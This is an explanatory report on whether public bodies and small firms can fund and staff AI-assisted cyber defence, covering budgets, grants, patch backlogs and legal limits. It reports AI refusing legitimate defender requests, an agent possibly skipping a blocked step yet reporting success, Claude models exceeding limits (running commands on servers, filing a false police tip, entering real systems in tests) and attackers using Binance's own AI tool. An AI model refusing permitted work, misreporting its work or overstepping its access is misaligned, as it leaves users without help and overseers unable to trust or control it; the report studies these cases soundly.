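The best evidence on public budgets comes from the United States, where the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO) and the consulting firm Deloitte survey state security chiefs every two years. The *2026 NASCIO-Deloitte Cybersecurity Study* covers the latest survey, which opened in late October 2025 and was answered by the security chiefs of all 50 states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands.

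| Security chiefs who reported | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A budget cut | 2% | 0% | 16% |
| A flat budget or a rise of up to 5% | 54% | 53% | 55% |
| A rise of 6% or more | 35% | 40% | 22% |
| Lack of money as one of their top five barriers | 25% | 35% | 59% |

Eight states had cut their security budgets, three of them by more than 5%. Even a flat budget buys less each year as salaries and technology become more expensive. The survey gives percentages, not dollar amounts, and security spending is hard to measure because many states spread it across larger technology budgets. It is also unclear when the cuts happened, because the printed question refers to 2023 and 2024, dates that may be left over from the previous edition.

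The share of security chiefs who were very or extremely confident that their state's data was protected fell from 48% in 2022 to 22% in 2026. Deloitte's *State CISOs Report Lower Confidence Across the Public Sector Cyber Ecosystem* (2026), the press release about the study, gives the 2026 figure as 26%, but the study's text and chart both show 22%. Chiefs were even less confident about local governments and public universities, with 63% doubting that these were protected, up from 35%.

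These are opinions, and a chief who learns more about the threats may lose confidence even if the state's defences haven't changed. The chiefs answered months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the fall in confidence was not a reaction to it. Fewer of them saw AI-enabled attacks as a major threat than in 2024 (55%, down from 71%).

Of the 51 security chiefs who answered, 23 already used generative AI in their security work and all but one of the others planned to, so a lack of interest does not seem to be the problem. Some used it to sort alerts and summarise events, which costs far less than searching large codebases for unknown flaws.

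NASCIO's second survey, conducted with GDIT and published in September 2026, asked state technology chiefs about critical infrastructure. Nearly 90% saw cyberattacks on it as a high concern, and 73% included its protection in plans for their whole state, StateScoop reported. Yet 22% had no dedicated money for it in their budgets, and 31% funded local bodies, compared with 65% that funded the state's own executive agencies. At least two in five of these chiefs had a plan that covered infrastructure but no money in their own budgets for the local bodies that run much of it. Some of those bodies may get money from elsewhere, such as water charges or local taxes.

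### The federal money that towns relied on

Congress created the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program in 2021. A state that receives a grant must spend at least 80% of it on services for local governments and add some money of its own, according to SC Media's *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants* (2026). One state told NASCIO and Deloitte that it had used the grants to provide 85% of its local governments with services such as security training and protection for individual computers. Other states bought devices for two-factor login.

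The programme had problems before its future became uncertain. About 39% of security chiefs called the grants inadequate, and another 37% said more money would help. Some found the application process complicated. A state that is cutting its own budget may also struggle to pay its share. One chief said local bodies had been slow to take part because they doubted the money would last.

State and local associations want Congress to provide $300 million a year. The United States has about 90,000 local governments, including school boards and special districts, so the 80% share, split evenly, would give each less than $3,000. In the illustration above, that would pay a specialist to check six or seven reported flaws. It makes more sense for a state to buy one service and share it among its towns, as many states do. Anthropic's credits are worth much less, at most $10 million for all 100 places.

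Members of both houses of Congress have introduced bills to fund the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program until 2033. On 1 September, Quinlan reported that restoring the programme was NASCIO's top request to Congress (*Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities*, 2026). On 2 November, technology leaders from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still asking Congress to reauthorise it (StateTech, *States to Congress*, 2026). There is no sign that Congress had done so by early December.

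Local governments have also lost a free service. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), run by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, warns its members about attacks and helps them respond. Its federal funding ended in 2025, and it now charges for membership. In 2024, 57% of state security chiefs said their state turned to MS-ISAC after an incident, compared with 24% in the latest survey. NASCIO and Deloitte think the fees may have contributed to the fall. The smallest towns probably find the new fee hardest to pay, but the survey covers only states.

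In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to restore the centre's federal funding and wrote to every governor asking them to support local cyber defence (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Warner unveils bill to restore cyber information-sharing program funding*). The bill does not appear to have become law by December. Governments can now use grant money to pay for membership (CIS, *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*). This helps governments that still have grant money, but it makes the centre's income depend partly on a grant programme that Congress hasn't renewed.

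### What small companies can afford

Much less is known about small companies' budgets, and Congress is still trying to find out how well the government helps them. On 23 June 2026 the House of Representatives unanimously passed a bill that would have the Government Accountability Office evaluate federal cybersecurity assistance to small businesses and study how attacks affect them. Representative Rob Bresnahan, a cosponsor, said many small businesses lack the money and expertise to defend themselves, according to Ripon Advance's *Bresnahan’s bipartisan cybersecurity bill advances to Senate* (2026). He also said small businesses were 210% more likely than larger ones to have cyber incidents. If this means incidents per company, it would be surprising, because large companies have many more computers and employees to attack.

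A separate Senate bill would require a report telling small business owners which federal tools they can use, according to Law360's *Bipartisan Sens. Float Bill On Small Biz Cybersecurity Tools*. If owners need such a report, some existing help probably isn't reaching them.

Judging by the research costs above, a small company that writes software can afford to scan it. Running a small open-weight model on its own computer would avoid token charges, but could cost more in staff time. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) found that such models typically took one to four hours per project and raised many false alarms. Bandit, a free conventional scanner, took less than a minute. If a developer spends two days sorting false alarms, their pay for that time would exceed a $50 saving on tokens.

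### Why falling prices help less than they seem to

Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. If the cost of searching for security flaws fell at the same rate, a search that costs $13.44 today would cost about $1 in December 2027.

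But none of the five benchmarks tests security work, and answering an exam question is a much shorter job than searching a codebase. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated that token prices, adjusted for quality, roughly halve each year, but it found no clear fall in the price of a completed task, because newer reasoning models use more tokens.

A customer also has to change models to get most of the savings from falling prices. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) puts the yearly fall in quality-adjusted prices at 71%, but models that stayed on sale became only 14% cheaper on average. When weighted by usage, the average price of those models rose by about 11%. A startup can switch to a cheaper model in an afternoon, but a public body may have to test the new model and get it approved first, so it keeps paying the old price for longer.

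Epoch AI's estimate also tracks the price of a fixed level of ability, while a defender who wants the newest model is buying a higher level. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge extra when they first reach a new level. In their data, the cost of a given score falls by 66% per quarter at first, so a defender could save two-thirds of the price by waiting three months, but might leave flaws open in the meantime. The newest models have also become cheaper per token, but that doesn't always make each task cheaper. CloudZero cites independent tests in which Fable 5.2, at its maximum effort setting, cost about twice as much per task as Fable 5.1, although its tokens were 20% cheaper.

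The cost of repairs depends mostly on wages, equipment and lost service, which don't change with the price of tokens. In the illustration, a 13-fold fall in token prices would cut the cost of scanning by 92%, from $100,000 to about $7,700, but checking the 250 reports would still cost $100,000. The combined bill would therefore fall by 46%. An agency that spent the savings on more scanning would probably have more reports to check.

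Better tools should also make checking cheaper. Korda and Evron's scanner, for example, builds a sealed test environment and tries each suspected flaw there, which could save a specialist some of the four hours. But a cheaper model won't lower the price of a new pump controller or shorten the time staff have to run a plant by hand while an engineer installs it.

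## Do defenders have the staff to act on what AI finds?

Staff have to confirm and rank each flaw an AI model reports, repair it or wait for the supplier's patch, and then test and install the fix. If reports arrive faster than staff can handle them, a backlog builds up, and a dangerous flaw can wait for months behind trivial ones.

### How a repair queue grows

The following example uses assumed numbers for a state agency that maintains some of its own software.

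- Three security staff can each spend 20 hours a week on reported flaws, or 60 hours in total.
- Each report takes one hour to confirm and rank, two hours to repair, and two hours to test and install.
- Ten reports a week arrive before the agency uses AI, and 40 afterwards.
- Staff handle reports in the order they arrive.

| Situation | Reports a week | Staff hours per report | Closed a week | Backlog after 12 weeks | Wait for a report that arrives then |
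|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 5 | 10 | None | Less than a week |
| AI speeds up discovery only | 40 | 5 | 12 | 336 | 28 weeks |
| AI also drafts repairs, and staff check each in half an hour | 40 | 3.5 | 17 | 274 | 16 weeks |
| Repairs take no staff time at all | 40 | 3 | 20 | 240 | 12 weeks |

Faster repair helps, but the backlog still grows because people have to confirm each report, then test and install each fix. To keep up with 40 reports a week, the team would have to cut the total time per report from five hours to an hour and a half.

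Repair speed matters even more once the surge is over. Suppose that after 12 weeks the agency is back to ten reports a week. Without AI repairs, the team can close only two more reports a week than arrive, so clearing the backlog takes 168 weeks, or more than three years. With AI-drafted repairs, it takes about 38 weeks. The surge may well be temporary, since Cisco's security researchers expect it to level off once AI has worked through old code, according to *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026).

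The team could also confirm and rank all 40 reports but repair only the four most dangerous flaws. That would take 56 hours a week, so the team could just keep up, but it would spend over 70% of that time on confirming and ranking.

### A real backlog

The US National Vulnerability Database helps organisations decide which flaws to patch first. Its analysts add a severity score and a list of affected products to each published flaw, and security tools around the world use this data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the database with contract staff, whose contract lapsed in February 2024.

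By June 2024, NIST had a backlog of about 13,000 unprocessed flaws, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). NIST had promised to clear the backlog by the end of September, which meant processing about 6,200 flaws a month, but it has never processed more than 5,000 in a month. The inspector general estimated that even a fully trained team doing nothing else would have processed only about 5,300 a month. By the end of 2025, the backlog was over 27,000.

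NIST's staff processed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026). In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every flaw and began to concentrate on those most likely to cause widespread harm. It said it would move backlogged entries from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category and return to them "as resources allow".

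NIST had little choice, but its decision passes work on to everyone who relied on the database. A bank can buy the missing analysis from a commercial service, while a small town has to do the analysis itself or go without.

### Does four times as many flaws mean four times the work?

Randy Rose, who heads security operations at the Center for Internet Security, said in November that software makers and researchers had disclosed about 4,274 vulnerabilities in October 2025 and 17,060 in October 2026. He attributed the increase to more people and better AI tools looking for flaws, not to worse software. He added that about 90% of disclosed flaws are not practically exploitable, so the rise is no reason to panic (Quinlan, *AI is supercharging vulnerability discovery*, 2026).

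Most organisations' workload has probably grown much less than fourfold. Many of the flaws are in products they don't use, and one update can fix hundreds. Microsoft's monthly release covered 1,415 vulnerabilities in October, up from an average of about 100 before June, according to Talos, Cisco's threat research unit. But an office computer typically gets its Windows fixes in one monthly package, which takes about as long to install whether it fixes ten flaws or a hundred. Rose's warning that every disclosure means one more patch to track, test and install applies better to suppliers that release their fixes separately.

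Staff can't ignore 90% of flaws without first working out which ones are dangerous. Severity scores are an unreliable guide. When the inspector general's staff scored the same flaws independently, they agreed only 12% of the time, though NIST replied that its own analysts train for months and double-check every score. The number of dangerous flaws may also be growing. If they made up 10% of the total in both years, they increased from about 430 a month to about 1,700, but Rose gave no separate figure for 2025.

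The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used has grown more slowly than the number published. Hinton reports that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities rose 37%. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, as Greig (2026) reports in *Google*. The monthly rate was about two-thirds higher in 2026. Both counts leave out attacks that nobody has noticed yet.

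In June, researchers expected the number of flaws that need urgent attention to stay flat, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*. They said part of the overall rise came from two large catalogues expanding and adding old records. Google's later count suggests they were too optimistic about urgent flaws. Their forecast of 66,000 flaws for the year also looks low, since Rose counted more than a quarter of that number in October alone.

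Staff also have less time for each urgent patch. Google's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation mainly to attackers quickly turning serious flaws into working attacks, rather than to a large increase in flaws unknown to the supplier. Attackers may be using AI to compare a patched program with the old version and work out what the patch fixed. An organisation that takes a month to install an update therefore runs a greater risk than it used to, even if the number of updates hasn't increased.

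### How many people are available?

Few local governments can spare even the three specialists in the example. *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that 80% of local-government respondents to a 2024 survey had fewer than five dedicated security employees. A city or county office may have one person handling all its technology or security. About 35% of local governments met a benchmark for good security practice, compared with 46% of state governments.

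CISA is supposed to help towns and utilities, but nearly 1,000 of its employees, almost a third, have left or lost their jobs since January 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). The administration's budget for the next year proposed cutting up to 766 more full-time posts, while CISA's acting director told staff he planned to hire more than 300 people for critical roles (Axios, *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*). In September about 250 prospective employees were still awaiting clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). The agency is giving priority to operational teams and regional staff, who are probably the most useful to a town or utility.

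Even 300 new employees would replace less than a third of those who left, and they would need time to learn the job. NIST, for example, signed a new contract for its database in May 2024 but did not have a fully trained team until November. It is unclear how much the losses have harmed CISA's work. Some experts doubted the agency's effectiveness even before the cuts, and in August Democratic members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office to investigate.

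Britain's central government has similar shortages. In 2023–24, the latest year with audit figures, one in three government cyber security posts was vacant or filled by temporary staff, according to ITPro's *NAO warns that UK government doesn't know how vulnerable its IT systems are*. About 70% of specialist security architects, who design protections for whole systems, were temporary. Departments blamed low pay and civil service recruitment rules. In several departments, more than half the cyber posts were vacant, according to the National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025).

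Temporary staff do useful work, so these figures don't mean that a third of the work goes undone. But contractors take their knowledge of old systems with them when they leave. *UK Government Shifts to Service-Led Cyber Governance After Audit* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the civil service's deputy security chief, Breandán Knowlton-Hung, was still citing the one-in-three figure in September 2026.

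Small companies often rely on outside staff for security. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* found that 64% of small businesses and 70% of medium ones had an outside security provider. Among the smallest firms, 44% had one, and only 3% had someone in an IT role looking after security.

### Why old systems stay unpatched

When a supplier goes out of business or stops supporting a product, its customers may be left with a known flaw and no patch to install, however many staff they have. They can replace the system, but other systems may depend on it, perhaps in ways nobody fully remembers.

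Operational technology is even harder to patch. An office computer can restart overnight to install an update, but a pump controller may have to run until the next planned shutdown, which could be months away. A utility often has no spare controller to test the update on, and the supplier may refuse to support a machine with changes it hasn't approved. If the update fails, the town could lose its water. An engineer may sensibly leave the flaw unpatched and protect the controller in other ways, such as cutting it off from the internet, limiting who can log in and watching for unusual commands. Setting up these protections also takes skilled staff.

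Old systems are common, but there is less evidence about how long they stay unpatched. Small utilities have them, and so do large manufacturers, one of which told the UK survey that its machines relied on old software that would not meet Cyber Essentials, the government's basic security standard. British departments had at least 228 outdated systems in March 2024, and the government did not know how vulnerable they were. Departments had no fully funded repair plans for half of the vulnerable ones (Civil Service World, *Government must address cyber security staffing shortage, NAO warns*). In June 2026 a parliamentary committee found that outdated and insecure systems were still common across the public sector (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Rewiring the state*, 2026).

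In the 2025/2026 survey, only 34% of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days, barely more than the 32% that Murphy and Stone cite from the previous edition. The share was 73% for large businesses, 56% for medium ones and 20% for charities. These figures don't measure how quickly organisations actually patch, because a firm with a policy may miss its own deadline and one without a policy may have computers that update themselves. Only 29% of businesses had a list of their critical assets. Without one, a company can easily overlook an old application, as Equifax did.

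### Can AI do the work of missing staff?

Christian Napier, Utah's director of AI, argues that security teams now have to use AI (Kinkade and Knell, *Cyber in the AI Era*, 2026). He has a good case when it comes to ranking reports. In the example above, the team that repaired only the four most dangerous flaws needed 56 hours a week, including 40 to confirm and rank reports. If AI cut that step from an hour to 15 minutes per report, the team would need 26 hours a week.

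The AI would make mistakes, and if it wrongly dismissed one dangerous flaw in ten, the team would miss about 20 a year. But a team working through reports in order of arrival would leave every dangerous flaw unaddressed for months, so even imperfect ranking would probably be better.

Most of the measured results come from organisations that write software. Claude Security's customers owned their code, had developers who understood it, and patched quickly. Volunteer maintainers received reports but no extra staff, and they fell far behind. There are no comparable results for small public bodies. The Center for Internet Security began a pilot with OpenAI in September but does not appear to have published any results. Most of the organisations the British researchers interviewed did not use AI for cyber defence. One small business said it would want an AI security product to have the equivalent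 of an accountant's qualification before giving it access to spreadsheets.

Some large savings in staff time don't require a frontier model. A central British service scans thousands of public bodies for about 1,000 kinds of weakness visible from the internet, and sends each warning to the people responsible. According to figures from Knowlton-Hung, reported by Poireault, the median time to fix weaknesses in internet domains fell from about 50 days to eight. Local teams made the repairs themselves, so a lack of staff can't fully explain the earlier delay. But these weaknesses are probably much easier to fix than a flaw in an old payroll system.

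NIST could also have saved time by not repeating other people's work. Until June 2025 it calculated its own severity score for every flaw, although by that August nearly 80% of the organisations that submit flaws to the database were including scores. The think tank ITIF's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for Growing Cyber Risks* (2026) recommends that software find duplicates and missing information while experts handle the complex cases. A security team could divide its work the same way.

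Installing patches is harder to hand over to AI because a bad change can stop a service, just as an attack can. In mid-November 2026, a series of outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and others, and some governments lost email and shared files. Quinlan reports that IT administration problems, not attacks, caused the outages.

Even where no rule requires a person to approve each change, someone has to know which systems can go offline and when, keep a working backup, and be available if an update fails. One employee could approve 40 AI-written patches a week in ten hours, at 15 minutes each, but the approval would add very little safety if that employee can't tell a good patch from a bad one. A small town may do better with a contractor whose specialists supervise the AI for many clients, though someone at the town would still have to decide when its systems can go offline.

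## What do law, ethics rules and model refusals stop defenders from doing?

Even a well-staffed security team with a capable model can't use the model for everything. Computer-crime law bars the team from other people's systems. Public bodies must follow rules on AI and data, AI developers block some requests, and professional norms limit what a team may reveal about a flaw. These limits range from criminal law to a cautious official's reading of an unclear rule.

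### Testing other people's systems and striking back

Suppose a county suspects that the company running its payroll has left a server open to attack. An AI agent could probably check within minutes, but the county doesn't own the server. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to get information from a computer by intentionally accessing it without authorisation, and victims can sue over serious losses. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, unauthorised access is a crime even if the intruder takes nothing. Good intentions are no defence under either Act, so the county needs the company's permission.

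The county also can't strike back at an attacker. If it finds its stolen files on a server abroad, it can't legally break in to delete them. Police and intelligence agencies can get legal authority for such operations, but towns, hospitals and utilities generally can't. Bills introduced in Congress in 2017 and 2019 would have let victims enter an attacker's computer under some conditions, but neither passed. The ban probably deprives defenders of little, because a thief can easily keep a second copy of the files. It also prevents serious harm, since attackers often work through computers they have hacked, and the server could belong to a hospital.

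The law does more harm when it deters researchers who want to find flaws and warn the owners. For example, trying a newly discovered flaw on hundreds of internet-connected pump controllers without each owner's permission is legally risky in both countries. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't change the Act, bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. Researchers have firmer protection when they test federal civilian agencies' systems, because a 2020 CISA directive requires those agencies to publish policies that authorise outsiders to test listed systems and report flaws.

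Britain has moved slowly towards a similar protection. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a "statutory defence" for researchers who spot and share vulnerabilities, Computer Weekly reported. When an MP asked whether it would cover threat intelligence, the study of attackers and their methods, Jarvis replied on 23 February that a review of the Act was still under way (Parallel Parliament, *Cybersecurity*, 2026). MPs raised the issue again in a debate the next day (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026). One proposal would have made ministers examine whether the Act helps or hinders the security of critical infrastructure. Another, from the Conservative opposition, would have required the government to review the case for a statutory defence within a year.

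In May the government put the reform into its National Security Bill. The CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for the change, called this "a genuine turning point", according to The Record, but said the test was whether the defence would be clear and workable. Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, thought the proposal "much narrower" than the safe harbour researchers had hoped for. The Record asked the National Cyber Security Centre how many of its staff held chartered status, a professional title, but the agency declined to say. The question suggests that the protection may depend on such a title, which few volunteers or small-town IT officers are likely to have. The 1990 offences apply unchanged until a bill becomes law.

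Supporters of reform say the Act stops useful warnings from reaching the operators of critical systems and may push British companies towards foreign security firms. But a very broad defence could let an intruder caught inside a hospital's network claim to be doing research. A defence that required researchers to do no damage, take no more data than necessary and report promptly would address much of that concern without requiring them to hold a particular title.

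### AI and data rules for public bodies

A benefits office might want AI to lock a claimant's online account when a login looks suspicious. A lock could stop a thief within seconds, but a mistaken one could leave a family without money for food. In the United States, the main rule for federal agencies is M-25-21, a White House memorandum issued alongside the purchasing rules in April 2025. It treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. The agency must test such a system before using it, write an impact assessment, monitor the results, train its staff, arrange human oversight and give people a way to appeal.

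A tool that scans the same office's source code doesn't decide anything about a claimant, so it would normally fall below that threshold. The type of system also matters. An AI tool that can shut down a pump or a power line is much more likely to count as high-impact than one that recommends a patch.

| | Main safeguards | Is cybersecurity exempt? |
|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | M-25-21's assessment, oversight and appeal rules for high-impact AI | No general exemption, but the memo doesn't cover national security systems |
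| European Union | The AI Act's rules on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk AI | Partly: tools used solely for cybersecurity don't count as "safety components" of critical infrastructure |
| United Kingdom | No general AI law; data protection law lets people contest significant automated decisions, and central departments publish records of some AI tools | No general exemption, though national security can justify exceptions |

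The EU's exemption appears in the Act's introductory text, which guides courts but doesn't bind them as an article would. It also wouldn't help with every security product, since an employer that uses AI to judge its workers' behaviour from their login records could come under the Act's separate rules on employment. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, in most cases to December 2027 at the latest.

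Rules on data can block a tool that AI rules would allow. A hospital under attack may want an outside model to read its server logs, which can contain patients' names and appointments. In the United States, the hospital must first have a contract with the AI company that meets the requirements of HIPAA, the health privacy law. European data protection law recognises network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data, but only as far as necessary, and the hospital must still choose a supplier that protects the data properly. The rules for classified information are much stricter, and staff may put it only into systems approved for its classification level, however urgent the attack.

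These checks protect patients' data, but the delay they cause is harder to justify. A log of patients' names can't be made private again after a leak, so the hospital has good reason to settle the contract first. However, if it starts negotiating during an attack, it has already lost most of the benefit of using AI. The hospital could avoid part of the problem by removing names from the logs or running an open-weight model on its own computers, if it has staff who know how.

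The harm from waiting for human approval also varies, from slight to serious. Intruders can spread through a network while the only IT officer is asleep. An organisation could reasonably let AI disconnect an office laptop without approval, because the worst likely result is an annoyed employee, and still require a person to approve anything that would stop a pump or lock out the public.

### When a model refuses a defender

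An AI developer's usage policy may permit security work on a customer's own systems, but the model may refuse a request, or a separate filter may block it, because it resembles an attack. For example, an analyst who finds a malicious program on a town's network needs to know how it survives a restart, which is the same information someone would need to write such a program.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models refuse to help defenders. The researchers, at the AI company Scale AI, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 on 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in the United States. Student teams in the competition protect live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The researchers counted flat refusals, deflections such as advice to consult a professional,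 and answers too vague to act on.

| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 | 6.6% |
| System hardening (closing off ways in) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Reading logs | 0% |

The models refused much more often than average on some of the tasks that matter most during an attack. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. Students who used those words may also have been asking for riskier things, although Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups of requests as equivalent in meaning. The reported rates imply that only about one request in 20 contained such words, so the comparison rests on roughly 120 such requests.

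Students who explained that they had permission were refused more often. The refusal rate was 21.8% for requests that mentioned the competition or the defending team and 11.6% for the rest. One plausible reason is that attackers often falsely claim to have permission, so a model may treat any such claim as a warning sign. A chatbot can't check whether a student is telling the truth, which is a good reason to verify users outside the conversation, as the developers' approval programmes now do.

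The study is a poor guide to refusal rates in December 2026. It tested three models from 2024, and each exchange had only one question and answer. Newer models can do more damage, and their developers have added stricter filters. The Claude Opus 5.5 test that The Hacker News described shows how strict these filters can be, but it is weak evidence of how they handle a town's ordinary questions. Repeating the competition study with current models, with and without approval, would be much more useful.

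Refusals may do more harm when an agent works alone. A person who gets a refusal notices it and can do the job by hand. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent could skip the blocked step, leave a system open to attack and still report the task as complete. They didn't test this. An organisation can guard against it by checking that each step happened.

Critics and defenders of refusals agree more than they appear to, since neither side wants a model to help a criminal rob a hospital. They disagree mainly about what a safeguard should look at. Campbell and colleagues want models to judge a user's intent from the wider conversation. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, consider stated intent unreliable and would judge the technical content of the request. Most of them work at the AI security company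 Irregular. They propose five questions:

- How much of an attack would the answer complete?
- How much harm could that attack do?
- How much expertise does the answer supply?
- How much could it improve someone's security?
- How often do legitimate users ask for this?

Under this scheme, a request to scan a private codebase for common flaws contributes little to an attack and is useful to many defenders. A request to write an exploit for each flaw contributes more. Fulfilling a request to also find targets on the internet and attack them would automate nearly the whole crime. A developer could allow the first request for everyone, the second for approved users and the third for nobody outside a controlled test.

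That would be better than blocking everything that mentions an exploit, but the scheme depends on expert judgement, and Linder and colleagues leave each developer to decide how much risk to accept. Developers would also apply it to one request at a time. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that harmless-looking requests can add up to an attack, as happened in the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude, so developers still need to monitor accounts.

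### Who may know about a flaw

Suppose a hospital uses AI to find a serious flaw in its patient-record software. Under the usual 90-day disclosure custom, it would at first tell only the supplier the details, because publishing them before a patch exists would help attackers. Other hospitals that run the same product would not know to disconnect it or watch it more closely.

The custom is less restrictive than people usually say. The hospital can tell its national cyber agency, and often a trusted group of similar organisations, without publishing anything. In July 2025, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, began a trial in which it names the affected product within a week of reporting a flaw but withholds the technical details. A hospital can't patch anything from such a notice, but it can make sure someone is available when the patch arrives.

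AI weakens the case for keeping a flaw secret for long, because an attacker with a similar model may find it independently. But AI also makes it more dangerous to publish flaws automatically after a fixed period. The 90-day disclosure deadline exists partly to put pressure on suppliers who ignore reports, and it works less well on volunteers who have received hundreds of them. Publishing Anthropic's whole backlog of unpatched open-source flaws on schedule would give attackers a long list of targets, so the finder has to consider whether a maintainer is ignoring a report or can't keep up.

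Since September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in their product. The Act doesn't place this duty on a hospital that uses the product, and it doesn't require the manufacturer to publish the details immediately.

### When AI tools went too far

Recent accidents give supporters of limits some of their best evidence. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) describes Claude models exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and obtaining data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world effects.

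In one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. It submitted a made-up tip through a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions barred it from logging in, entering personal data or buying anything, but not from submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. Police learned of it only when Anthropic told them nearly 12 weeks later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026).

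Anthropic attributes most of these cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. This is worrying in a security tool, because an agent told to check a town's network may reach a supplier's login page and continue past it. The town probably wouldn't have committed a crime, because the American and British offences require intent or knowledge, but it could still have to pay the supplier for any damage.

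More serious cases occurred in tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which Claude got into other organisations' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as severe. Most of that work probably involved no internet access, so the search doesn't show how often an agent with access would get into real systems.

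Britain's AI Security Institute saw a much higher rate when it tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. The usual cyber safeguards were off, and the task was to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. A hospital that uses the model to review code should expect far fewer incidents, but a professional red team might want to use it under conditions like those in the test.

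None of this is strong evidence for broad refusals. A filter that blocks questions about malware wouldn't have stopped a false murder tip. The incidents better support technical limits on what an agent can access, because a written list of forbidden actions will always leave something out. Anthropic switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could show that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

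The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 shows a different danger, in which an intruder takes over the defender's own AI. The attack began in June, when an employee looking for an AI coding tool clicked a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered program. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had learned who worked on its digital wallets. In September they approached another engineer with a fake job interview, and the engineer downloaded a test assignment that contained malicious code (Landymore, 2026, *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were*).

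On 20 October the attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help reach two more engineers' computers. Ori Segal, who runs a company that detects suspicious activity in video calls, told The Jerusalem Post that no other step needed AI (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). He listed a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software among the causes. Landymore's headline blames employees' use of AI to write code, but a malicious advertisement for any other program could have worked just as well.

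The risk in the Binance case also applies to small organisations, perhaps more so, even though Binance is far richer than a county hospital and the details of what its AI tool did are still incomplete. A town with one IT officer has the most to gain from an AI agent that can log in everywhere, but an intruder who took over the agent would have the same access. Giving the agent read-only access, with separate approval for changes, would be less convenient but would keep most of the benefit of AI in finding flaws and sorting alerts.

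### Firm law and local caution

The limits differ in how much freedom a defender has to interpret them.

| Limit | What makes it binding | Who can relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Entering another organisation's system | Criminal law | The system's owner, by giving permission |
| Putting classified data into an unapproved model | Law and government security rules | Only the authorities that approve the system |
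| Sending personal data to an outside model | Law, with conditions | The organisation, if its contract and safeguards meet those conditions |
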